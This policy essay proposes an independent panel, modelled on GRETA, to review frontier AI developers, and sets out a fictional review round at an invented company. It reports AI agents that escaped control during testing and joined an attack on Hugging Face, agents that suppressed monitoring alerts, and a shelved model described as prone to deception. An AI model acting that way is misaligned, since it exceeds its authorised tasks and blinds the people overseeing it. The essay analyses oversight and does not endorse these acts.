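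The complaint accuses OpenAI of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that OpenAI allegedly told Bonta's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta wants penalties of $2,500 per violation. At one violation per incident, the penalties would total about $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI, although a court could count violations differently. An order to change how the company tests its models would matter more. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta is seeking such an order and also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged practices.

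Bonta also alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. If that is right, three invited researchers with no legal powers saw far more than the state attorney general did. That would support GRETA's belief that people are more open with a reviewer who cannot punish them. But OpenAI also controlled what METR looked at. The team studied one week of one incident, while Bonta was asking about all the incidents.

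Both sides have used voluntary disclosures in the dispute. OpenAI cited the independent report as evidence of its openness. According to Boone, Bonta pointed to OpenAI's October announcement that agents inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts. Other developers could reasonably conclude that it is safer to disclose less. Comparing the number of incidents each company reports before and after the lawsuit would show whether they are disclosing less.

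METR probably did more to establish what happened, and the legal threat may have done more to keep OpenAI's leaders working on it. The breach had a clearer effect than either. OpenAI's internal records could settle much of this. If managers approved the main security changes in the last week of July, neither METR nor the fifteen states can have influenced them much.

### The model OpenAI shelved

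OpenAI made a more expensive decision in September without any known outside recommendation. Reuters reported on 28 September that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after internal tests. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model fell short of the company's standards for alignment, meaning how reliably a model does what its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more prone to deception and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

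A company gave up a planned release of a flagship model because of what its own staff had found. The staff could act on the result before the release, which a public report months later could not have stopped. None of the scorecards or reviews above is known to have had a comparable effect.

Still, outsiders may have influenced the decision indirectly. GPT-6.1 Astra reportedly had some of the same faults that METR had described a month earlier, and OpenAI was under investigation in California. The decision became public the day before the company signed the White House Accord. A manager who might have approved the model in June had good reasons to be more careful by September. To judge how much influence outsiders had, one would need to know when OpenAI adopted the standard that the model failed, and whether any earlier model would have failed it too.

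The decision also depended on whether the company was willing to believe its own warnings. In June, OpenAI's staff had an accurate report of what the agents were doing but let the test continue.

### Who can make a company respond?

Employees have forced at least one quick change. In 2024, former OpenAI staff exposed exit agreements that barred them from criticising the company, and OpenAI dropped the restriction within days of the press coverage. Later that year it published its whistleblowing policy, also under public pressure according to *Call on AI Companies*, which asks other developers to publish theirs. Employees were less successful when they raised concerns privately. OpenAI reportedly ignored their warnings about cybersecurity before the Hugging Face breach. An outside reviewer could be most useful to the staff who gave those warnings, much as GRETA may be to reformers inside a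 ministry.

There is little evidence that customers leave AI developers over poor safety, and in the best-known example a large customer wanted fewer limits. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic lost a contract with the Pentagon after it refused to allow unrestricted use of its model. The Hugging Face breach gave OpenAI's customers little reason to leave, since the company says the breach did not affect their data or service. Figures on contracts cancelled after a bad review or an incident would help show how customers respond, but companies rarely publish them.

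Investors can set conditions. In 2025 SoftBank made part of a large investment in OpenAI conditional on the company changing its corporate structure. There is no well-documented case of an investor making funding conditional on a safety review. Loan and share agreements would show whether any investor has done so.

Insurers helped make nuclear inspections effective, but they have not yet done the same for reviews of AI developers. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several large American insurers had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from ordinary business policies. An insurer that refuses to cover a risk cannot reward a company's improvements with a lower premium. If insurers start to cover frontier developers, researchers could check whether a better review leads to a lower premium.

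Courts have a stronger record, and a single lawsuit brought a visible change to a product faster than any scorecard has. In August 2025, a family sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had guided their teenage son to suicide, and the company announced parental controls within about a week. California Attorney General Rob Bonta said he was "encouraged" by its response, according to Bloomberg's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025), but at least eight states have since sued over harm from the chatbot.

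Governments have acted fastest. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model within days of its release, and the company complied. The order shows the strength of legal power, but it isn't evidence of reviewers' influence, because the department cited national security and no outside review of Anthropic's safety framework. California Attorney General Rob Bonta had power over OpenAI in 2025 because the company needed his approval to restructure. He obtained a binding agreement that includes a committee to review the safety of each model.

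Europe may soon provide better evidence. The EU's AI Office, the OECD and the Future of Life Institute ask many of the same companies overlapping questions, but only the AI Office can fine a developer for a bad answer. If companies tell it much more than they tell the other two, its power to fine them is a likely reason. Outsiders can compare the answers only if the AI Office publishes enough of what it learns.

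## Who would appoint an AI review panel, and what standard would it apply?

GRETA can question a government because that government joined a treaty giving GRETA the right to do so. The treaty also sets the duties GRETA checks, and no state can change them alone. Frontier AI developers have accepted nothing comparable, so a GRETA-style panel of experts with no power to punish would need another source for its right to question them and for the standard it applies.

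### What could take the treaty's place?

A statute would come closest to GRETA's model. A legislature could require every large developer to answer the panel's questions, admit its delegations and let it publish its reports, without letting the panel fine anyone. A court could still punish a company for obstructing a review, for example by refusing to answer, but it could not punish a company because its review was unfavorable.

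The main limit of a statute is its geographic reach. A panel set up by California or the European Union could question companies that do business there, but it would have no right to visit a laboratory in China. A legislature can also repeal a statute by an ordinary majority.

A government accord would be faster. Six companies have already promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors, and the administration could also ask them to accept a common panel. But a company could later legally refuse to let the panel in, and a new president could drop the arrangement. The government could make the promise firmer by buying AI only from companies that accept review, but the panel would then depend on an administration that is also one of the companies' customers.

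Developers could also sign a contract with each other and with the panel. It could run for six years, require two years' notice to leave, and let the panel go to an arbitrator if a company denied it access. On paper, that would bind a company more tightly than the trafficking Convention binds a state, which can leave on about three months' notice. Competition authorities might examine an agreement between rivals, though one to accept visits should be easier to defend than one to delay products.

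The companies most in need of review can decline to sign a contract, and those that do sign will bargain over the panel's powers. A contract could still be a useful trial, because if the panel showed it could visit developers without leaking their secrets, a legislature would find it easier to make the visits compulsory.

### The Council of Europe's own AI treaty

GRETA's parent organisation already has a treaty on AI, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence ("the AI convention"), which opened for signature on 5 September 2024. Parties must keep the development and use of AI consistent with human rights and democracy. They must also adopt measures to identify, assess and reduce risks, including tests before first use where appropriate. Safety frameworks have a similar purpose.

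Within two years of joining, each party must report on what it has done, and it must report periodically after that. A Conference of the Parties, made up of government representatives, decides the format of the reports, discusses problems and can recommend how to apply the treaty. Each party must also have at least one independent domestic body to oversee compliance, with the powers, expertise and money to do so.

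The AI convention has something like GRETA's Committee of the Parties, but it doesn't provide for a standing group of independent experts like GRETA, country visits or an expert report on each state. The Conference may propose ways to bring in expertise, and governments could add an expert group through a further agreement. Even then, the experts would evaluate states. They could ask Norway whether its oversight body reads developers' safety frameworks, but they would need new powers to question a developer directly.

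The treaty is also weak on private companies. Parties must apply it to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For all other companies, a government can either apply the treaty's main obligations or take "other appropriate measures", and it can change its choice at any time. In *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy*, a report for the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, the Icelandic parliamentarian Ævarsdóttir (2024) called this a "significant loophole". Negotiators had settled the treaty's scope at the last stage, in a group open only to potential parties, which left other participants no time for meaningful debate. The report also proposed that national oversight bodies have investigative powers and that parties protect whistleblowers, but the final text includes neither proposal.

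Three parties or signatories have announced whether they will apply the treaty's main obligations to companies, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. Norway will apply them, and Ukraine will take other measures. The EU will apply them through its AI Act, which developers have to obey anyway.

More importantly for safety frameworks, the AI convention also does not cover research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The OpenAI model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face was unreleased. A lawyer could argue that an attack on another company brings the testing under the convention, but a review panel should not have to win that argument before asking about an unreleased model.

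The treaty is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, including at least three from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU, which is not a member state, ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). On 23 October the Dutch Treaty Database listed 21 signatories and no other ratification. Most frontier developers are based in the United States, which has signed but not ratified, or China, which has not signed.

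The Council of Europe can also deal with companies directly. In October it announced an agreement with Microsoft to cooperate on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. But agreeing to cooperate does not by itself commit a company to admit inspectors.

### What governments chose at the United Nations

Parties that design their own review may choose to review each other. The parties to the UN convention against organised crime, for example, considered copying GRETA but settled on peer review by governments.

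They had first tried questionnaires. According to Rose's *The Creation of a Review Mechanism for the UN Convention*, just under half of the parties completed the first set and about a third completed the second. The convention's secretariat also wrote to individual states about provisions they were not following, but few replied.

At a meeting in October 2008, some governments acknowledged that self-assessment did not go far enough. The United Nations' *Draft report* (2008) on the meeting records support for adding peer review, along with demands that any system be "non-intrusive" and respect state sovereignty. Some speakers raised the possibility of a separate system for the trafficking protocol, which might have allowed something more like GRETA.

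Campaigners wanted more but were also willing to give up penalties. In its leaflet *What is a review mechanism?*, the anti-trafficking alliance GAATW held up GRETA as an example and asked for independent experts and country visits. It also promised governments that the review would neither punish nor rank them, and suggested that the review could counter the American TIP Report. Manavalan cites the legal scholar Anne Gallagher's view that the opposition to ranking was a direct reaction to that report. A harsh grading system run by one country may therefore have made governments warier of grades in general.

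The negotiations took about ten years, longer than those on the treaty itself. Rose found that governments mostly agreed on peer review and argued much more about money and the role of NGOs. Cuba, Egypt, Malaysia, Singapore and South Africa were among those that opposed giving NGOs a part in the reviews.

Under the system they adopted in October 2018, two governments review a third government's answers to a questionnaire without visiting the country. The documents stay confidential unless the government under review releases them. NGOs can join a discussion after the official working groups have adopted their reports, but they may not mention any particular country's situation.

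Eight years later, only Estonia, Israel, Italy and Canada had finished the first of four stages, according to Tennant (2026). The whole programme is due to end in 2031. Tennant calculates that completing 70% of the reviews would take 700 years at the pace of the first five years, or more than 30 years if the reviews already well advanced are a better guide. Tennant calls the calculation crude, but no plausible version of it puts completion near 2031.

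Many European governments accept visits and published reports from GRETA but also agreed to a UN system that has neither. The UN negotiations had to satisfy a much larger and more varied group, including governments that did not want outsiders examining their criminal justice systems at all. An AI panel would probably be similarly weak if every major developer had to agree on its design. A few willing companies or a single legislature could set up a stronger one.

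Peer review also has a particular drawback for AI, because the people checking a developer's security would work for its competitors. American nuclear companies inspected each other's plants, but they began when most of them were not competing for the same customers.

### Who should choose the members?

GRETA's members are elected by the governments they review. This works tolerably well because each of the 48 voting states has only about 2% of the votes. If the six companies in the White House Accord elected a panel in the same way, any four of them could fill every seat. Companies also share an interest in lenient reviewers. Governments are less united on trafficking, since a country where victims end up has good reason to want stricter checks on the countries the victims come from.

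Governments could choose the members instead. They answer to voters and do not lose sales when a report is critical. But the US government buys AI from some developers and has quarrelled with at least one, Anthropic, over how the military may use its model. An administration could use appointments to protect a favoured supplier or make trouble for a company it disliked. If several governments chose the members together, it would be harder for any one of them to control the panel, but they would take longer to agree.

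A mixed body looks better than either. The Global Network Initiative's board shows that such a body can accredit reviewers and judge their findings, though a group may walk out, as the Electronic Frontier Foundation did. For an AI panel, companies could hold a minority of seats on an appointments committee. They could challenge a candidate over a specific conflict of interest, but could not block someone for having criticised them. Panel members could serve a single term of perhaps six years, which would avoid a weakness of GRETA, whose members need their government's nomination for a second term.

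The reviewed parties can weaken a panel by underfunding it, no matter who appoints its members. Manavalan argues that governments may deliberately underfund independent monitors. In 2017 Finland's national rapporteur on trafficking had one staff member working on the subject and €15,000 a year, which did not cover the cost of the annual report. In Romania, the office that monitored anti-trafficking policy also coordinated it, and its reports mainly presented good results. An AI panel would be safer if it were funded by a levy on developers that a legislature or contract fixed for the whole evaluation round, so that a critical report could not lead to a smaller budget the next year.

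Independence also has a drawback. Manavalan found that independent monitors hear more from NGOs but are less likely to get information from the authorities. Developers might be equally guarded with a panel they did not choose, so the panel would need a firm right to see documents.

### Experts with ties to the companies

Many of the people who best understand frontier models have worked for or received money from a developer, or own shares in one. A panel that excluded all of them might not be able to tell a good test from a bad one, but if it appointed them without conditions, it would struggle to persuade anyone that its reports were fair.

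Shares are the simplest conflict of interest to deal with, because a member can sell them before taking a seat. Keeping a shareholder out of the review of that one company would not be enough, because someone with shares in Google could gain from a harsh report on OpenAI. If a candidate cannot sell their shares in a private company, the appointments committee should probably choose someone else.

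Former employees can stay out of the review of their old company, just as GRETA's members stay off the delegation to their own country. They may also have signed agreements not to criticise the company, and OpenAI once had such agreements with departing staff. A member bound by one could hardly sign a critical report, so the company should have to release them from it first.

Members' future jobs are a harder problem. The panel would review every frontier developer, so copying the Global Network Initiative's one-year ban on seeking work with an assessed company would shut its members out of most of the industry. Some good candidates would refuse to serve, and the rest would need decent pay. A one-year ban still seems reasonable, since a member who hopes to join a developer next month has an obvious reason to review it gently.

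Free access to models can also make a tester feel obliged to the developer, even one such as METR that takes no payment. If every developer had to give the panel the access it needed, its members would have no reason to feel grateful for it. Companies should not choose their own reviewers either. Anthropic wrote the rules for selecting its external reviewers, which are in a section of its policy.

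These precautions work better on a large panel. If four members had ties to one company, a panel of seven would have only three left to review it, while a panel of 15, the size of GRETA, would have 11. Some seats could go to specialists from nuclear safety, aviation or computer security, who have fewer ties to AI companies and know how large organisations hide problems from themselves.

### A standard the company can rewrite

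Unlike the parties to the trafficking Convention, each AI developer writes its own standard and can revise it when it likes.

Anthropic's dated list of versions shows how quickly this can happen. The company issued a new version of its policy on 24 February 2026, revised it three times in April and May, and had a fifth version in effect by 8 July. Anthropic provides a marked-up comparison for each of the April and May revisions, but not for the February version, which changed the most. A comparison might have been hard to read after a full rewrite, but without one, outsiders had to work out for themselves what had been removed.

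A weaker framework can also mean a weaker legal duty. GovAI notes that company frameworks were a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU. In California, for example, if a company removes a promise from its framework, the state may no longer be able to enforce it.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, set safety measures for each level of dangerous capability. If its models advanced faster than its safety measures, the company would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The February 2026 version dropped that commitment.

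Anthropic's main reason for easing its safety restrictions was competition. An executive said it made no sense to make "unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. A board member defended a more flexible policy rather than "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Anthropic also blamed a lack of effective regulation, as Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports. In its announcement, Anthropic said it was keeping what had worked and adding measures to make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

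In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi writes that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some have concluded that no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything. The blogger also asks why any other company should make such a promise if Anthropic cannot.

Anthropic's argument has some merit. If several companies have similar models, a pause by one may delay a danger only briefly and leave the most careful company with less influence over what happens next. But Anthropic already had competitors in 2023. A promise to stop is useful mainly when stopping would hurt the company that made it, and dropping the promise for that reason removes most of its value.

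Whether Anthropic broke its promise or only withdrew it depends on whether, in February 2026, the company had or expected to have soon a model that would have required a pause under the old rule. If so, the revision spared it from having to either pause or break its word. If not, it gave up the promise before the promise had any effect, which is a less serious retreat. The published policies cannot settle this, but a review panel could find out by comparing dated test results with drafts of the new policy.

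The company's reasoning also supports a common rule, because a developer that objects to pausing alone would have much less reason to object if its competitors had to pause too.

### Three ways to set the standard

A panel could judge each company against its own framework, against a minimum standard for all companies, or against both while also reporting whenever the company weakens its framework. The panel would judge the same events differently under each approach.

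| Event | Own framework | Common minimum | Both, with weakenings reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic drops its promise to pause | No breach once the new version applies | A failure only if the minimum includes a duty to pause | The report records the lost promise and the company's reasons, whatever the minimum requires |
| A company finishes its tests three days late | A breach | No failure unless the minimum sets the same deadline | A small breach of the company's own rule |
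| A company publishes a vague framework with no clear thresholds | Probably a pass | A failure | A failure to meet the minimum |

Judging companies only by their own frameworks is the easiest way to start, because the texts already exist. It also rewards companies for promising little, because a promise to test "as appropriate" is much harder to break than a promise to meet strict deadlines.

A common minimum would fix this and make companies easier to compare, but someone would have to write it. If all the developers had to agree on it, the least willing would have the most influence, as the UN negotiations suggest. The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice would be a better starting point, since OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have already signed it. Anthropic's industry-wide recommendations could supply stricter rules for discussion.

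The minimum could be short. It might require thresholds clear enough for an outsider to tell when a model has crossed them, tests before release and before wide internal use, a named person who decides, and a stated consequence if safeguards are not ready. The panel could ask for changes to the minimum between evaluation rounds, so that it kept up with the technology without changing during a review. Some companies would still treat the minimum as all they had to do, which is a good reason to keep checking whether they meet their own promises as well.

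Combining both standards with a record of weakenings seems the best of the three options. The panel would judge each decision by the version of the framework in force at the time, so that a later revision could not excuse an earlier breach. It would also list each change that loosened a rule, alongside the company's explanation, much as GRETA publishes a government's comments with its report.

The list should classify each change separately. Anthropic's February version dropped the promise to pause, but it also provides for regular Risk Reports and outside review. A single verdict of "stronger" or "weaker" would hide one or the other. Some changes would be hard to classify, such as Anthropic's earlier decision to test less often in the hope of testing better.

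Companies might respond by promising less from the start, so that they have fewer promises they could be reported for weakening. The common minimum would limit this, because a framework that promised too little would not meet it.

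## How would the questionnaire, visit and report work at an AI company?

A review panel could take an AI developer from questionnaire to published report in about four and a half months, compared with about 20 for GRETA's latest evaluation of Romania. The invented example below follows one round at a company called Northmere. It assumes that a law or contract gives the panel a right of access, and that the panel judges Northmere against the company's own safety framework and a short minimum standard for all developers.

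Northmere released three models in 2027, called Tern, Plover and Curlew. It also gave staff an unreleased model, Heron, to help them write code.

| Date | Step in the illustrative round |
|---|---|
| 10 January 2028 | The panel sends Northmere a questionnaire about 2027 and asks outsiders for evidence |
| 7 February | Replies are due |
| 21 February | The panel names the safety tests it wants Northmere to rerun |
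| 6–10 March | Two panel members and four staff visit |
| 3 April | The panel sends Northmere a draft, and sends outsiders the passages that rely on their evidence |
| 17 April | Comments and requests for redactions are due |
| 5 May | The panel adopts the report |
| 19 May | Northmere's final comments are due |
| 22 May | The panel publishes the report and the comments |
| 20 November | Northmere reports what it has done about each recommendation |

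### Questions that ask for records

Northmere has four weeks to reply, while a government has four months to answer GRETA. A government has to collect answers from many ministries and agencies, whereas Northmere keeps most of the relevant records on its own systems. Replying would still take a lot of staff time. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* suggests that a company can reduce the burden by appointing one person to deal with the reviewers and checking its own compliance first.

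If the panel asked whether Northmere tests its models before release, Northmere could answer by quoting its framework. These questions are harder to answer that way:

1. List every model that you released in 2027 or that more than 50 staff could use. For each, give the dates of first internal use, every threshold test and release. Mark each test that you ran late, cut short or waived, and attach the approval.
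2. For every test result close to a danger threshold, supply the raw scores, the number of attempts the model had, and the results of any other runs.
3. List every occasion on which safety staff advised a delay, a restriction or more testing. Who made the decision, and what did they decide?
4. List every incident in which a model exceeded its permissions, including during testing. When did the first alert occur, when did a person look at it, and when did someone stop the model?
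5. For each safeguard your framework requires, give the dates on which it was running for each model, including models that only staff could use.
6. Supply every version of your framework that was in force in 2027, with the internal papers explaining any change that loosened a rule.
7. List the outside testers you used, the access they requested and did not get, and what you did about each of their recommendations.
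8. How many staff and contractors raised a safety concern? How long did each wait for an answer, and what changed as a result?

GRETA similarly asks governments for case law and yearly statistics as well as legislation. The seventh question goes further than the opening of a comparable item in the AI Safety Index survey, where the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked whether a company had commissioned outside tests before release, who did them and which risks they covered. OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs and the American and British government institutes. That answer is useful, but a reader would also want to know what the testers asked OpenAI to change.

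Northmere could leave an embarrassing model or incident off its lists. The panel can look for gaps by comparing the answers with records that staff keep for other reasons, such as access logs, bills for computing power and the on-call rota. Northmere would need to explain a large training run that appears in the computing bills but not in the first answer. This method would catch careless omissions more reliably than deliberate fraud, since a company determined to deceive the panel could also alter the logs.

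Northmere wrote in its first answer that about 400 employees began using Heron on 4 August 2027, and that it ran its first cybersecurity threshold test on the model on 23 August. The company followed its own framework, which requires tests before public release and does not mention internal use. But it did not meet the common minimum, which requires tests before wide internal use.

### Who would play the part of the NGOs?

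GRETA relies on NGOs to tell it when an official answer leaves something out. Few organisations have comparable knowledge of what happens inside an AI company. The panel could instead combine information from former employees, contractors who test or label data, outside evaluators, security researchers who have reported flaws, and large customers. If one of Northmere's models had broken into another company's systems, the panel should also hear from that company.

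These people would send evidence in confidence by 7 February, and the panel would talk to them by video before the visit. For instance, a former tester might say that staff rushed the Plover tests in July, and the visitors could then ask for July's logs.

Many of these witnesses have something to lose, such as a contractor who wants more work or an outside evaluator who wants access to the next model. That pressure also affected METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot review of how four developers used AI agents internally. Former employees depend less on the company, but some leave on bad terms, and what they know goes out of date. The panel should therefore use outsiders' evidence mainly to decide where to look, and try to confirm it in the company's records.

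Northmere would also have to tell former staff in writing that their confidentiality agreements don't prevent them from talking to the panel.

### Five days at Northmere

The six visitors work in three pairs. Each pair holds two interviews a day from Monday to Thursday, for a total of 24 interviews. The panel chooses the interviewees from staff lists, and no manager or company lawyer sits in.

| Day | Interviews | Records |
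|---|---|---|
| Monday | Engineers who ran the threshold tests | Raw scores and test logs for all four models |
| Tuesday | Security and on-call staff, including the night shift | 60 serious monitoring alerts, drawn at random |
| Wednesday | Staff who prepared each release | Release approvals, waivers and the messages about them |
| Thursday | Contractors, and staff who have raised concerns | Files from the concerns channel, and minutes of the safety committee |
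| Friday | The chief executive, the head of safety and the board member responsible for safety | Anything still missing |

The visitors meet the executives last so that they can ask them about the findings. If the head of safety says on Friday that staff handle every serious alert within 24 hours, the visitors can compare that claim with the 60 serious alerts they have already checked.

The sample size is based on the chance of missing a problem. If staff mishandled a share *p* of all alerts, the chance that a random sample of *n* contains none of the mishandled ones is roughly (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 5%, that chance is 21% for a sample of 30 and about 5% for a sample of 60. The visitors must draw the sample themselves from the complete list. For rare events, such as waived tests, they should read every file.

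Staff may behave better when they know reviewers are coming. But most of the records in the sample date from 2027, before the questionnaire arrived, so good behaviour in March 2028 cannot change them.

Getting people to talk is harder. Homewood and colleagues write that employees may keep quiet because they fear retaliation, doubt that speaking up will change anything, or stand to gain financially if a release goes ahead. They may also worry that an admission will end up in a lawsuit. Private interviews reduce the fear of retaliation but don't remove it. If just three people knew about a waived test, Northmere's managers could easily guess who described it to the panel. The visitors should ask such a witness where the paperwork is, then cite only the paperwork. Interviewing 24 people also helps, because being on the list reveals little about what anyone said.

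OpenAI has agreed stricter terms with Apollo Research, an AI evaluation organisation that is placing a team of six inside the company for four months. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the conditions in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. The rule guards against publishing gossip or a misunderstanding, but it also gives the company some control over what its staff can reveal. A better test for the panel would be two independent witnesses or one document, and the company could dispute the result in its comments.

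### Can visitors judge tests they did not run?

Reviewers with the right expertise can judge a good deal from documents. In May, METR (2026) reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report and concluded that the evidence did not adequately support the company's conclusion about automated AI research. One problem was a survey of staff about how they used the model. METR thought it showed little about the overall risk because of its sample size, its wording and the difficulty people have in estimating how much AI speeds up their work. METR could see these faults without repeating the survey.

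Reviewers with more access can also disagree more precisely. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A panel could issue the same kind of split finding, which is more informative than a pass or a fail.

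The panel cannot tell from documents whether staff ran a test as they described, so it asks Northmere to repeat three tests. It chooses the one whose result was closest to a threshold, one that an outsider has criticised, and one at random. It names them two weeks before the visit because some take days to run. The panel sets the conditions, and Northmere's engineers run the tests while two of the panel's specialists watch.

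Suppose Curlew had solved 46% of the tasks in a cybersecurity test, with one attempt at each, just below Northmere's threshold of 50%. In the rerun, the panel allows five attempts per task because a patient attacker could keep trying, and Curlew solves 58%. Northmere's framework doesn't specify the number of attempts, so it is unclear whether the model has crossed the threshold, and the panel cannot call the release a breach of the framework. It can report both scores and recommend that Northmere specify the number.

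Some tests have results that no visitor could interpret with confidence. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people are discussing audits before there is much to audit. Companies seldom make structured claims about risk that an outsider could confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. A good score on an alignment benchmark may only show that training taught the model to do well on it. For such tests, the panel can check whether Northmere did what it promised, but it should report that nobody yet knows how much the result means, because a firm grade would mislead readers.

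### What happens when the company refuses?

On Wednesday the visitors ask for the messages that Northmere's safety team and its chief executive exchanged in the week before Curlew's release. Northmere refuses, saying the messages contain legal advice.

The panel first offers Northmere two narrower options. Northmere's lawyers could remove the legal advice and show the rest, or one panel member could read the messages on a company computer without taking notes away. Northmere has until Friday to accept one of these offers or explain in writing why it refuses both.

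If it still refuses, the panel publishes what it asked for, the company's reason and the question it could not answer. The entry might read: "The panel could not establish whether safety staff advised against releasing Curlew." *Frontier AI Auditing* goes further and would have auditors draw adverse inferences when a company withholds access without adequate justification, as standards for financial auditors already provide. The panel could adopt a mild version of this, recording that Northmere had not shown that it followed its rule, without claiming that the company had broken it, because a refusal may have an innocent explanation.

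In METR's pilot, by contrast, each company could leave without public notice until it approved the use of its private information. The report names Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI as participants, but if a fifth company had started and dropped out, readers would not know. This rule was probably a reasonable concession to get a first voluntary exercise started. In a regular review, it would let a company leave unannounced as soon as the reviewers found something bad.

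Northmere may still prefer one awkward paragraph about its refusal to publishing the messages. The panel can't penalize a refusal, but it can make refusing less attractive by listing refusals on the first page of the report and repeating the request every year. A panel set up by law could also ask a court to order access.

### One finding at each grade

A full report on Northmere might contain a dozen recommendations. These three use GRETA's verbs, and each lists the evidence that would let the panel mark it as done.

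| Grade | Finding | Recommendation | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urge | About 400 staff used Heron for 19 days before Northmere tested whether it had crossed the cybersecurity threshold. This failed the common minimum. | The panel **urges** Northmere to complete its threshold tests before more than 50 staff can use a model. | Access logs and test dates for every model over the next six months |
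| Consider | Northmere requires staff to review serious alerts within 24 hours. They missed the limit in 9 of the 60 cases sampled, mostly at weekends. | The panel **considers** that Northmere should have trained staff on duty every day. | The weekend rota and a new random sample of 60 alerts |
| Invite | Northmere's concerns channel works well and every employee who used it received an answer. Contractors may use it too, but several did not know that. | The panel **invites** Northmere to keep the channel and to explain it to every contractor. | A short anonymous survey of contractors |

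The second finding could arguably be an "urge", since a missed alert can do more damage than a late test. But the grade, like GRETA's verbs, does not measure harm. The panel could therefore add a sentence to each recommendation on what might go wrong. For the alerts, it could say that if an agent began attacking another company on a Friday night, it might continue until Monday.

### What must stay secret, and who decides?

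Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for not publishing everything about its safety work: some of the information could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Both are good reasons to redact parts of the panel's report. The panel should also withhold the names of people it interviewed. But it should not remove the date of a test, the job title of the person who waived it, or the fact that a company broke a rule. Those details may embarrass Northmere, but they would do little to help an attacker or a competitor.

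By 17 April, Northmere asks the panel to remove three things from the draft:

- **The software flaw that Heron exploited in a test.** The panel agrees, because other companies have not fixed the flaw yet.
- **The computing power used to train Curlew.** The panel replaces the figure with a broad range.
- **The fact that 400 staff used Heron before Northmere tested it.** The panel refuses, because the finding depends on it and the company has given no security or trade reason.

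If Northmere objects to the third decision, the dispute goes to an arbiter whom neither side can replace during the round, perhaps a retired judge with a technical adviser. If the company decided alone, it could remove the worst findings, and if the panel did, Northmere might respond by showing it less. The passage stays out of the report while the arbiter considers the dispute, because it can be added later but a secret can't be withdrawn once published. The rest of the report appears on time, with the missing passage marked as disputed.

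Current agreements between evaluators and companies contain some of these rules. In its November review of Anthropic, METR could say whether the company had removed anything and whether METR's findings depended heavily on the removed material. Apollo's agreement lets OpenAI request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Anthropic had more power under an earlier arrangement. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the company could have vetoed their review for METR. Anthropic removed nothing and did not use the veto, but if it had, readers might never have known about the review.

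Readers should be able to see every redaction. A black bar of the same length, labelled "security", "trade" or "privacy", would replace each redacted passage. The reviewers would state whether each finding relied on redacted evidence and give the total on the first page. METR has already published a similar count, noting that it had read five passages omitted from the public version of an Anthropic report.

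Even a visible redaction can mislead if the remaining words give the wrong impression. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, the company said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. It thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The panel should therefore replace any number it removes with a sentence that preserves how sure the company was. In this case, the sentence could have been "The company's estimate is close to the threshold and may be above it."

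The panel could also leak information by accident. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole a key to its accounts for public AI models in March and systematically probed its systems in May. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. A panel holding secrets from ten developers would be a much more attractive target. Its visitors should therefore read the most sensitive files on Northmere's premises and computers, and take away only the notes they need for the report. But Northmere could in principle track which files they open, so they should also open plenty they don't need.

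### Fixed rounds or a review for every release?

By the time the panel publishes its report on 22 May 2028, Northmere might have released two more models. Todd points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 less than three months after Opus 4.5, and its Mythos model two months later. At that pace, a company releases four to six models a year. Ten such companies would release 40 to 60, so a five-day visit for each model would mean about one visit a week all year.

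A yearly round is still worthwhile because some things change slowly. A company where managers ignore warnings in March will probably still have that problem in May, whatever model it is selling. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends matching the frequency of checks to how fast the subject changes, by reviewing governance and safety culture once or twice a year, reviewing releases and incidents as they occur, and monitoring the behaviour of deployed systems automatically. The panel should state on the first page of its report which models and which version of the framework it examined, so that nobody applies a finding about Curlew to its successor.

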